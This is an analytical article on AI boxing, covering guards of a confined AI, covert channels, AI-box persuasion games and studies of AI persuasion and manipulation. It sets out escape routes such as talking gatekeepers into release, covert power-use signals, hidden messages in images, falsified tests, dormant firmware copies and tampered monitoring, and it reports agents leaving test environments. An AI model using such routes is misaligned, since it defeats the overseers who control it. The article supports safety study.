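# Human guards of a boxed AI, and the risk when a guard leaves

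## Boxed AI and the people who guard it

An AI box is a setup that cuts an AI system off from the world except for a few chosen, limited channels. A channel is any path by which information passes between the AI and people or things outside the box. Builders provide some channels on purpose, such as a screen and a keyboard, but there can also be unplanned ones, such as a power meter whose reading rises when the AI works harder. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki entry by Bloom and Multicore on the safety research website AI Alignment Forum, describes the hope that a powerful AI will be harmless, even if its aims are bad, when it can only exchange limited messages with a human contact.

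Much of the difficulty in boxing an AI comes from its contact with people. Guards, meaning anyone who keeps the AI confined or deals with it during its confinement, can let it out. They can also leave when their contracts end, taking knowledge or aims that the AI gave them, and build something dangerous outside the box. Worry about departing guards has led to a proposal to kill them when they leave. Whether that proposal makes sense depends on what the box is for and what the guards do in it.

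### Why anyone would confine an AI

The case for a box starts from the possibility of an unfriendly AI, a powerful AI whose aims would lead it to harm people, whether or not it bears them ill will. For example, an AI built solely to factor large numbers could factor more of them with more computers, so it has a reason to take over every computer it can reach and to stop anyone from switching it off. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) start from the more general thesis of "basic AI drives", which holds that an AI with almost any goal will come to seek self-preservation, self-improvement and resources. They do not treat the thesis as settled, but suggest that even if it is false, planning for it may still put an upper bound on how hard the problem could be.

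One alternative is not to build such a machine. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought this hopeless. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The only bans he mentions come from fiction, and his argument is about incentives, so it best supports the weaker claim that a country or company abstaining alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Even that is enough to make people look for a cautious way to build the machine.

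Another alternative is to give the AI safe aims, which Babcock and colleagues agree is the real goal. They describe two properties to work towards: value learning, in which the AI learns what people value and furthers it, and corrigibility, in which the AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. An AI with both would need no box. But they worry that developers will not get this right on the first attempt, as experience with software suggests, so developers have to test. The same three authors had already warned in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that testing an AI of human-level intelligence may itself be unsafe. An unsafe AI would have reason to falsify its test results, or to hide dormant copies of itself in the firmware of nearby devices. They propose the box for use during testing and say it is not a long-term solution.

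Other writers have wanted to get useful work from a boxed AI that nobody yet trusts. Vinge credits the engineer Eric Drexler with the view that people could confine superhuman machines with physical barriers or built-in rules, then examine and use the results safely. In *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) discusses a similar idea, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. He finds it safer than an unconfined AI, though it could still manipulate its users. A test ends at some point, but a box used for ongoing work could run for decades, and hundreds of guards could leave the job in that time.

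Vinge did not think Drexler's version would work. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. Vinge thought that over some years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. This escape depends on a master who reads the advice and acts on it. Vinge did not think built-in rules would work either. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly weaker than an unrestricted one, and that competitors would build the unrestricted one.

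### From leaking programs to AI containment

Computer scientists worked on confinement long before there was a powerful AI to confine. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, set out the problem for ordinary programs in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. For example, a firm might feed its payroll into a tax program that another company owns. If the program gives wrong answers, the firm has those answers as evidence, but it will generally see no sign if the program secretly passes the payroll to its owner. Lampson's confinement problem is to run the service so that it can't transmit information to any program except its caller.

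Lampson listed the ways the service might leak the data. It could write the data into a file for its owner to collect later, or encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to receive. It could also alternate between calculating and reading from disk in a pattern that another program detects from changes in the machine's performance. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, one that nobody intended to carry information at all. Noise does not close the channel, because a suitable code will get the data through, perhaps very slowly, as long as the service has any effect on the machine.

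Total isolation, in which the confined program can call no other program, would stop the leaks. Lampson judged it quite impractical, because even an ordinary request to the operating system can carry information. In the scheme he considered workable, the customer decides in advance what goes into the bill and the covert channels. The operating system then enforces these choices, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unneeded disk reads. A customer who finds this too expensive can settle for a limit on how fast the data leaks. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

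Lampson's problem differs from AI boxing in one respect that matters for guards. He put no limit on what the program could tell its caller, because the caller was the party he wanted to protect. With a boxed AI, the caller is a guard, and the answers themselves may do the damage. Lampson's transitivity rule says that if a confined program calls a program that its own caller does not trust, that second program must be confined too. If the rule applied to people, a guard who takes in the AI's output would have to be trustworthy or stay in the box. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next, which a person cannot do. The analogy is loose, because he was not writing about people, and a guard can recognize a bad idea and refuse it.

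Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied the problem to AI. His essay *The AI containment problem*, published by IAI, starts from Lampson's rules. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) had already defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked whether people could study advanced AI in an environment from which nothing leaks. Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for a more secure box, but claimed only that it might delay the harm while people benefited from the AI.

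By 2017 the discussion had moved closer to practical engineering. Babcock and colleagues sorted containment by how much it burdens researchers. Light containment uses familiar tools such as firewalls and virtual machines. Medium containment adds moderately burdensome measures, such as preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment might allow only a small number of yes-or-no answers, which the system shuffles before anyone sees them. They expected developers in a race to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. They were not confident in light containment either, because every major sandboxing product they examined had had a critical vulnerability revealed within the previous two years. They added that unplugging the network cable would not be enough, because an AI could still tamper with the tests, the monitoring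 and the hardware it runs on.

### The crew of a sealed laboratory

A box with no output would be safe but useless, and any output that someone observes carries information out of the box. People also have to set the AI's tasks and, if the purpose is testing, eventually decide whether to release it. Software can do some of the work, such as filtering answers, but a person still acts on whatever passes the filter. Babcock and colleagues see one advantage over ordinary corporate security, which depends on the behavior of people throughout a large company. Very few people need to deal directly with a boxed AI, and an employer can screen and train them carefully. But those few could face "extremely clever trickery".

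A hypothetical laboratory helps distinguish the jobs. It is a concrete building with its own generator and no telephone line or network cable. The AI runs on computers in a locked inner room. A crew of twelve lives on site for three months, then a new crew takes over.

Four of the twelve are operators. They give the AI tasks through a terminal, such as designing a drug against a resistant infection, then read and score its answers. Two are gatekeepers, who talk with the AI at length to judge whether it is safe and have the power to release it. Each gatekeeper carries a key to the switch that would connect the AI to the outside world. The other six are outer guards, who watch the doors, search bags and tend the generator but never sit at the terminal. In a smaller laboratory, one person might do all of this.

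A guard is exposed after reading or hearing what the AI produced. Operators and gatekeepers become exposed on their first day of work. Outer guards should not be exposed at all, but an operator may repeat a striking answer to one over dinner. Babcock and colleagues suggest that an AI could also hide messages in images it produces, or vary its computation to shape a graph of its power use. The second method would use one of Lampson's covert channels, and could reach an outer guard who reads the generator's meter. They worry especially about messages that reach people without technical training, who may free the AI by doing something that looks innocent, such as plugging something in.

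AI developers today operate very differently from this laboratory. They offer their models to the public, and the models often act online, browsing websites and running code for users. Even test environments are not always isolated. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment the company had intended to be isolated and broke into another firm's systems. Later that month, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. Neither article mentions an AI persuading anyone to do anything.

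### How a guard can fail

The failure that gets the most attention is release, in which a gatekeeper lets the AI out. Much of the interest comes from AI-box games, in which one person plays the AI and tries to persuade another to release it. Bloom and Multicore list things an AI might say to its gatekeeper. It could promise wealth and power, or say that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases. It could also predict a disaster and, after the disaster happens, claim that it could have prevented it from outside the box. But release can also happen without persuasion by the AI. Babcock and colleagues point out that an employee might free it for ideological reasons, that a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies, and that people under great stress make mistakes.

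A guard can also fail to notice that the AI has escaped by some technical route. Babcock and colleagues want the box to have tripwires, which are automatic monitors that shut the AI down when they detect something abnormal. They worry that developers who suspect false alarms will ignore or disable the tripwires. In the laboratory, for example, an outer guard who sees the meter swing for the tenth time in a week might stop writing it down. Choosing loyal guards would do little to prevent this, because a loyal guard can also start to ignore alarms that seem false.

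A guard may also escape while the AI is still running. Suppose the laboratory requires the AI to stop before anyone passes the outer door, so that a person who leaves has no running AI to return to. An operator who slips out through the loading bay in the middle of a shift defeats this rule. What he does outside can still affect the AI, for instance if he comes back with a radio transmitter in his coat.

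Finally, a guard can leave with permission and still take out harmful knowledge or beliefs. Suppose an operator finishes her three months, the AI is turned off, the outer guards search her bag, and she goes home. She may remember how to make a dangerous compound, or remember part of a design for another AI, or hold a belief that the AI encouraged over those months. She need not intend any harm, and on one argument she may be acting for the AI without knowing it. Exit risk is the chance that a guard who leaves causes the harm the box exists to prevent. The bag search would not reduce this risk, and an interview at the gate would reveal only what she is aware of and willing to mention.

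## What role-played games show about talking a guard into release

In *AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list message of July 6, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) described how conversations about boxing an AI tended to go. Someone suggests keeping an AI boxed until its programmers are convinced that it is safe. Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objects that an AI smarter than any human would talk them into letting it out. The other person can't imagine anything the AI could say that would change their mind, so Yudkowsky offers a bet. He will play the AI, the other person will play the gatekeeper, and he will pay $10 if he can't talk his way out.

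### How the game works

The two players type to each other in a private chat for an agreed minimum time, usually two hours. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the gatekeeper must keep talking with the AI the whole time, so putting on music and looking away is cheating. But the gatekeeper may resist in any way, including using bad logic, flatly refusing and dropping out of character. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release it does not count, nor does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

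The AI player may lie and threaten within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player decides how things turn out in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one and declare that it works. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. There is only one gatekeeper, who has both the power and the right to release the AI and can't consult friends.

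After a game, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. The gatekeeper settles any dispute about the rules and announces a loss. Yudkowsky wrote these rules after the first two games, for which the players had agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. He says he followed the AI player's restrictions in those games anyway.

### The results

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. Nathan Russell gave up $10 by releasing the AI in March, and David McFadzean gave up $20 in July. Other people then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release the AI. The skeptical wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes his later account of three more games, with up to $5,000 at stake. He won the first and lost the other two. He stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose. Russell Wallace, one of the gatekeepers who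 beat him, wrote that he had treated release as a serious question but was never on the verge of releasing the AI.

According to Bloom and Multicore's wiki entry, Justin Corwin played far more games, 26 as the AI, and he too won many but not all of them.

Some of the most detailed reports come from a player known as Tuxedage, who lost a game as the AI around January 2013. Later that year, Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released the AI, had started the game unable to imagine what kind of argument might work and curious to find out.

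In September 2013 Tuxedage played the AI against the two highest bidders and lost to both. One of them, Alexei, had written that it was not that hard to say no. The stakes in each game were $300 for playing and $750 if the AI won, with the winnings going to a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Alexei also got a rule changed so that the gatekeeper would decide the facts of the story. He held out for two and a half hours, and the other gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, held out for five. Beforehand, Tuxedage had estimated a 90 percent chance of beating Alexei and an 85 percent chance of beating the anonymous player. Alexei had put the AI's chance against him at 2 percent, and the anonymous player had put it at less than 1 percent. Both gatekeepers said afterwards that they had come close to losing. By the end of the year Tuxedage reported a total record of three wins and three losses.

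*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, an account by Datawitch from about 2024, describes a game against a housemate called Ra, with no money at stake. Datawitch had at first dismissed the idea as a waste of time, because losing seemed impossible. They typed from separate rooms for about four hours, though they had agreed on two. What Ra wrote is still secret, but Datawitch eventually typed the release phrase, pushed the keyboard away and lay with head on desk until Ra knocked on the door.

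### From a human player to a superintelligence

In some of these games, the person playing the AI has talked the gatekeeper into releasing it. People have argued from this that a human gatekeeper is not a safe barrier against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because it would be more persuasive than a person.

One honest win is enough to show that a person has sometimes succeeded, and several players have reported one. But the results do not establish a success rate. Yudkowsky won three games out of five. Even if his gatekeepers had been a random sample of some larger group, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for his chance of winning would run from about 15 to about 95 percent. They were far from a random sample, because they had approached him and his stated policy was to play only with people who wanted to use a box and said they could not imagine being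 persuaded.

It is hard to tell which way this selection biases the results. People this confident might prepare badly, but they may also be unusually willing to follow an abstract argument to its conclusion. *AI-box experiment* contains the blunter charge that Yudkowsky beat his own followers and lost to outsiders, though elsewhere the same article describes his gatekeepers as random people who challenged him. Corwin's series might help here if more were known about it. A reader commenting on Tuxedage's account of the two wins remembered a series that may have been Corwin's, in which the gatekeepers probably came from outside Yudkowsky's circle. As the reader remembered it, everyone released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian who considered the whole field of artificial intelligence immoral. The reader called the memory "extremely fallible", so it is weak evidence.

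The reported games may also be a biased sample. A reader of Datawitch's post who had won as the gatekeeper wondered whether people bother to report wins they consider predictable. Another reader mentioned winning "with ease" against a friend in about 2015. Nobody knows how many games like these went unreported, but each one would make the AI players' real success rate lower than the reported rate.

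*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a persuasive advantage for AI systems well short of superintelligence, which makes it easier to accept that a superintelligence would persuade better than humans. But its power to persuade may still have limits. *AI-box experiment* gives the example of trying to convince a two-year-old who wants a cookie that he does not want it. The adult's much greater intelligence hardly helps. The comparison is imperfect because a gatekeeper can follow an argument, which a toddler mostly can't, and that ability is what makes a person open to arguments.

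The biggest weakness in the argument is that losing a game has much smaller consequences than releasing a real AI. A player who types the release phrase loses a few dollars, and nobody dies. Yudkowsky won both of his games for small sums but only one of three for large ones, which is what one would expect if people guard better when they have more to lose. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later said he had intended not to care about the money because he wanted to see the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win, and he still supported some forms of boxing. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* includes the objection that prison guards seldom free anyone voluntarily, even prisoners cleverer than themselves.

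But a large bet also distorts the game. A real gatekeeper who comes to believe that the AI is safe and that releasing it would save millions of lives has a strong reason to open the box. A player who reaches the same conclusion within the story still has a reason to refuse if $5,000 is at stake. So a player who ignores the money and takes the story seriously may be the better model of a real gatekeeper, if such players can be found.

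Datawitch replies that the game has lower stakes but is also much easier for the gatekeeper. Ra was an intelligent person who had a few hours. A superintelligence would know more and think faster, and it might face the same guard for eight hours every day. Datawitch does not claim that these differences cancel out exactly, and the games provide no way to check. The games give some reason to doubt a gatekeeper's resolve, but they can't show how well it would hold up in a real laboratory.

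### The dispute over secret transcripts

Most of these doubts would be easier to settle if outsiders could read the games. When someone asked to see the first two, Yudkowsky replied that readers would look at the transcript and decide it would not have convinced them. That is a fair point because the AI player chooses arguments to suit a particular gatekeeper, so a reader who is unmoved by what worked on Russell has learned little about what would work on the reader. Players also have private reasons for secrecy. Datawitch told Ra things that were not for publication, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. Tuxedage invented manipulative tactics and was disgusted by them.

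Critics answer that hiding the record of an experiment is contrary to scientific method. The secrecy matters most because it leaves room for the suspicion that the gatekeeper only agreed to say he lost. He may have taken a bribe, though the rules forbid it. Or, if he worries about AI, he could have decided without any prompting that a reported win for the AI would make people take the danger more seriously, and that this was worth some damage to his reputation. A win of that kind would not be evidence about real boxes, because nobody would release a dangerous AI to warn the public about dangerous AI.

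A correspondent raised an early version of this complaint, asking Yudkowsky what would happen if the AI player lied, starting with the promise to follow the rules. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that the gatekeeper judges any dispute and has to announce the loss himself, so the AI player can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. He added that getting this consent "shows something in itself". It does, but agreeing to misreport a chat is very different from agreeing to release a machine that might kill everyone.

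Yudkowsky's two losses are some evidence against outright fraud, since a person who had won by arrangement would have little reason to play strangers for thousands of dollars and then admit to losing. The losses are weaker evidence against a gatekeeper having been half willing from the start. Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, was impressed by the results but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been and what they imagined would happen if they gave in. He proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and suggest reasons for keeping the AI boxed, so that readers could judge the gatekeeper's resolve while the game stayed private. Yudkowsky added the suggestion to his page of rules.

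Another partial remedy is to let one outsider read the transcript. Alexei read the one from the anonymous gatekeeper's game and confirmed that the game took place and that the players kept to the rules. Someone also vouched for the game in which SoundLogic released the AI. A reader of Datawitch's post suggested that a trusted person also answer specific questions, such as whether there was a bribe or whether the gatekeeper gave in to spread the word about AI safety. This would address the worst suspicions without embarrassing anyone.

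### Certainty and rates

Yudkowsky calls the results of his games "strictly anecdotal evidence" on his page. He told his correspondent that the purpose was to show that people who could not imagine being persuaded were wrong, and a few games can be enough to show that. Datawitch was certain of winning but lost to a housemate. The anonymous gatekeeper had paid to prove that winning was trivial, and he won but no longer thought it was trivial.

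A careful laboratory, though, might claim only that a well-chosen gatekeeper has a 99 percent chance of never giving in, and the games do not refute that. Whether 99 percent is good enough depends on how many gatekeepers there are. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier, which has two gatekeepers at a time and replaces both every three months, would use 80 in ten years if nobody served twice. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55 percent. The real chances would not be independent, since an AI that remembers its earlier conversations could improve with practice. Requiring several gatekeepers to agree to a release would also change the calculation.

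The same arithmetic applies to the wagers confident gatekeepers offer. Under Datawitch's post, one reader offered to pay an AI player $10,000 for talking him into release, in return for $1,000 if the player failed, and another offered similar terms. Anyone who thinks the player has less than a one in eleven chance of winning should expect to profit from this bet, but one in eleven would be a terrible failure rate for a laboratory. The people making these offers may well believe their own risk is far lower, but the bet alone doesn't show that.

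### The gatekeeper who never listens

A gatekeeper can almost certainly win by reading each message, typing "no" and waiting for the next one. Yudkowsky's rules allow this, but Tuxedage thought it was against the spirit of the game and wrote rules that forbid gatekeepers to type "k" after every message without considering it. Even so, Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to resolve beforehand never to release the AI and to give half-hearted replies to difficult questions.

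In a laboratory, this tactic would defeat the purpose of having a gatekeeper, because one who has resolved to refuse whatever he learns can't judge whether the AI is safe. The laboratory would be safer if he had no power to release it. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser started on a role-playing game's forum, a participant called Decivre argued that people who only want to keep an AI imprisoned can store it on a hard drive and never run it.

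The objection is weaker if the AI is meant to work in the box permanently. A laboratory could still get its drug if the operator read the AI's design and ignored every request for freedom. Decivre suggested something like this, noting that psychologists and therapists talk with prisoners without holding the keys to their cells. Another participant, Arenamontanus, replied that an AI might not need to leave the box if someone runs its program on a connected computer or builds what it has designed. An operator who ignores pleas could still face this danger, which the game leaves out because accepting a blueprint doesn't count as a loss.

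Useful answers can also create pressure that no gatekeeper faces in the game. Suppose the drug works, and the AI has never asked to be released. Patients' families want the AI to work on other diseases, and the company's investors want it connected to a larger laboratory. A gatekeeper who has practiced refusing the AI may find these people much harder to refuse, especially since they may be right.

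### When release would be the right decision

A gatekeeper who releases the AI has not necessarily made a mistake. If the AI is safe and could cure diseases, people die while it stays in the box. Parole boards face a similar decision about prisoners who may be dangerous, and they base it partly on talking to them. Sometimes a board is right to release a prisoner, even though some of those it releases will offend again.

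Let p be the probability that a boxed AI is safe, G the gain from releasing a safe AI, and L the loss from releasing an unfriendly one, both compared with keeping it boxed. Release has a positive expected value only when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or when p is greater than L/(L + G). The probability must be above one half if the loss equals the gain, and above 99.9 percent if the loss is 999 times the gain. A parole board's worst mistake is terrible for the victims, but the harm is limited and the police can usually arrest the person again, whereas an unfriendly AI might harm everyone and might never be caught. Even when p is high enough, it may be better to wait if another month of tests would reveal more.

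A high threshold is of little use if the evidence is poor. King Shere, writing in the same forum thread, doubted that people could judge an AI's safety, because unreformed criminals seem able to convince parole boards that they deserve release. He was relying on media portrayals, which are weak evidence about real parole boards, but his reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose a gatekeeper initially thinks the AI is equally likely to be safe or unfriendly, and suppose either kind would convince her in conversation 90 percent of the time. Once she is convinced, the probability that the AI is safe is still 50 percent. If 90 percent of safe AIs but only 1 percent of unfriendly ones could pass some other test, passing it would raise that probability to about 99 percent.

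A guard's feeling of being convinced should count for very little by itself. A parole board can check a prisoner's account against court files and staff reports. A laboratory would likewise need evidence that the AI could not influence, perhaps from people who had examined how it was built. Good conduct in the box would be weaker evidence, since an unfriendly AI could fake it.

A gatekeeper in the game has no independent evidence of this kind. If she asks to inspect the AI's source code, the AI player tells her what she finds. The AI player may also specify how the AI was made, although the gatekeeper doesn't have to care. A gatekeeper who loses may therefore have been fooled, or may have reasoned correctly from the facts of the story. Alexei had his rule changed because he thought he might be compelled to release an AI if the story said that its makers had taken extraordinary care over safety.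 Release could be the right decision in such a story, and without transcripts nobody can tell how many of the reported losses were of this type.

SoundLogic's loss was probably not one of them. Some time after the game, a reader of Tuxedage's post asked whether SoundLogic stood by the decision to release the AI. After a fair bit of thought, SoundLogic did not, and described having gone through something like a phase of wanting to let it out. A gatekeeper may have no way to recall a released AI, so her doubts have to come before she opens the box. The game lets the AI player skip the week in which those doubts might arise, but a laboratory could require the gatekeeper to wait that week before deciding.

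## How people resist persuasion and keep watch in practice

The AI-box games had a few dozen players, and a person always played the AI. Since 2024, researchers have tested real AI systems on tens of thousands of people, which gives a much better idea of how much an AI can persuade someone in a conversation. These trials are less informative about guards, because the participants weren't guarding anything. The most useful evidence about guards comes from a prison break, experiments on people doing monitoring work, and an engineer who took the side of the AI he was testing.

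### How far AI systems can move people

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a trial in which 820 people had short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received personal information about the person they were debating. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people came to agree more with their opponent were 81.7 percent higher than in debates against a human who didn't have it. That increase would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. Without the information, the odds were 21.3 percent higher with GPT-4 than with a human, a difference that could easily have been chance in a trial of this size.

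This result suggested that an AI is most persuasive when it has information about its target, which would increase the risk to a guard who chats with the same AI for months. A much larger trial, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), gave this idea less support. In the trial, 76,977 people in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Giving the model information about the participant increased the average shift by less than half a point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence had a larger effect, moving people 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

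Neither trial pitted the AI against people with a strong reason to win. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both sides in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their first experiment, with 1,242 participants, some people earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz, while others earned money by steering quiz takers to an answer that might be right or wrong. Quiz takers followed advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 percent of the time and advice from paid humans 59.9 percent of the time. When the advice was wrong, they followed Claude 45.7 percent of the time and humans 35.4 percent. Claude was better than humans at deceiving quiz takers, but even with money at stake, they resisted its wrong advice more than half the time.

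AI systems faced their toughest human competition in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

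The AI seems to have beaten the debaters mainly by writing more and replying faster. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while a debater wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at a debater's length and speed, its advantage disappeared. More worrying for a guard, people could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with how much people felt their partner had lied to them.

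Pooled results from earlier studies look less dramatic. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no significant difference overall between AI and human persuaders. It combined only a few studies, and the choice of model, the type of conversation and the subject together explained about 82 percent of the variation between them. An average over such different setups is a poor guide to any one of them. A gatekeeper would have long conversations with a very capable model, which is closer to the 2026 experiments than to a study in which people read a paragraph by an older system.

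### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

Moving someone 13 points on a scale of agreement falls far short of persuading a guard to open the box. Participants in the 2026 debates usually talked for about 14 minutes about a policy they didn't control. Nobody had asked them to hold their position, and they lost nothing by changing it. A guard has a rule to follow and has been taught why it exists. She knows that the AI may try to get out. If she breaks the rule, she could lose her job and go to prison, and if the AI is unfriendly, she and everyone she knows could die.

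Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people do after a persuasive chat as well as what they think. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 participants, they asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. These are large effects, but signing a petition takes a minute and has no obvious downside for the signer.

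The AI setups that changed the most opinions differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Helping people plan when and how they would act, or leading them from a small commitment to a larger one, got more signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

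If guards respond in the same way, an AI would have a better chance with a guard who already half wants to release it than with a skeptic, because it would only have to get her to act, not change her mind. This extrapolates from petitions to something far more serious, and no one in these trials was asked to break a rule that mattered. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a guard is safe merely because she already knows the AI's arguments and has thought about them.

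*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that teaching guards to recognize manipulation would protect them less than a laboratory might hope. A guard who learned to dismiss every appeal to fear would still have to deal with ordinary arguments. The researchers ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, comparing conversations with a model to reading a set of one-sided cards. In the studies on public policy, a model told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, used at least one in 30.3 percent of its messages. A model with the same hidden goal but no such instruction did so in 8.8 percent. Both were more persuasive than the cards, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two models.

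Results in the same studies varied by setting, so a number from one setting may not apply in another. When the subject was food supplements, the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. Nobody has run an equivalent study on trained guards talking about releasing an AI, and the effect might be much larger or much smaller than in politics.

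The trials were also short, while a guard in the hypothetical laboratory described earlier lives with the AI for three months. She might become harder to persuade as she got to know it. Liu and colleagues saw some sign of this, since Claude's influence weakened over the ten questions as people discovered that it sometimes misled them. But people could discover this early because the researchers had assigned Claude right and wrong answers at random, whereas an AI planning an escape could tell the truth for eleven weeks before lying once.

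Persuasion by repetition has been carefully tested once, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot for everyday use and gave it to 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them had a version that argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. By the end, their support for a monthly payment had moved about one percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from no change. Support moved 21 points among participants who used a normal chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

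The effect was small largely because the chatbot rarely had a chance to make its case, so the result is less reassuring about hidden persuasion than it first seems. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive version had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but the share still reached only 60 percent. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favored it. This moved opinions about half as far as the open conversation had on basic income, and more than half of the change remained three weeks later.

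The two kinds of guard who talk with a boxed AI differ in this respect. An operator who asks for drug designs all day is in roughly the position of the people with the persuasive chatbot, since a plea for freedom would be out of place and she might report it. A gatekeeper's whole job is to discuss whether the AI should be released, so the subject comes up every day and he can't close the window and do something else. The large effects of open conversation are therefore more relevant to gatekeepers, though the reservations about rules and stakes still apply.

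Most of the effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the debate experiments again, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 trial, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after one month. A delay would thus weaken a gatekeeper's new conviction without removing it, provided he stopped talking to the AI in the meantime. The fading doesn't help if he can release the AI while his conviction is strongest.

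Averages also hide the people a laboratory should worry about most, those who are unusually easy to persuade. An AI that meets dozens of guards needs to find only one such person. In the quiz experiment, some participants followed Claude on only one question in ten, while others followed it every time, which would normally have meant accepting several wrong answers.

### The Clinton prison escape

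*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that AI-box games have had the wrong players, partly because prison guards seldom free anyone. It suggests that people who enjoy strange arguments and pride themselves on changing their minds make bad guards, and that it would be better to hire people with a simple, firm morality, perhaps prison guards or spies.

One reader replied that prisons are an easier case because most prisoners have little to offer a guard or threaten him with. A guard who let someone go would almost certainly be caught, and the prisoner would have to hide for the rest of his life. Another reader pointed out that a guard who released an AI could expect to be punished too. That is true if anyone is still able to punish him, but an AI could also promise much more than a prisoner can. Neither reader disputed that guards seldom free prisoners.

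An escape from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in Dannemora, New York, is a good test of that claim. Richard Matt and David Sweat, both convicted murderers, got out on June 6, 2015, through holes they had cut in their cell walls and a pipe beneath the prison. Searchers shot Matt dead about three weeks later and then captured Sweat. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a 150-page report on the escape a year afterwards. Her investigators conducted more than 175 interviews, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*, and spoke to Sweat.

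The two men got their tools from staff, though no guard opened a gate for them. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised inmates in the prison's tailor shop, smuggled in hacksaw blades and other items. She also brought Matt a road atlas and called about rental cabins where the men might hide, according to ABC7 New York's *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico*. Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape* reports that she later said the two men had enticed her into a fantasy. She had promised to drive the getaway car but did not come on the night of the escape.

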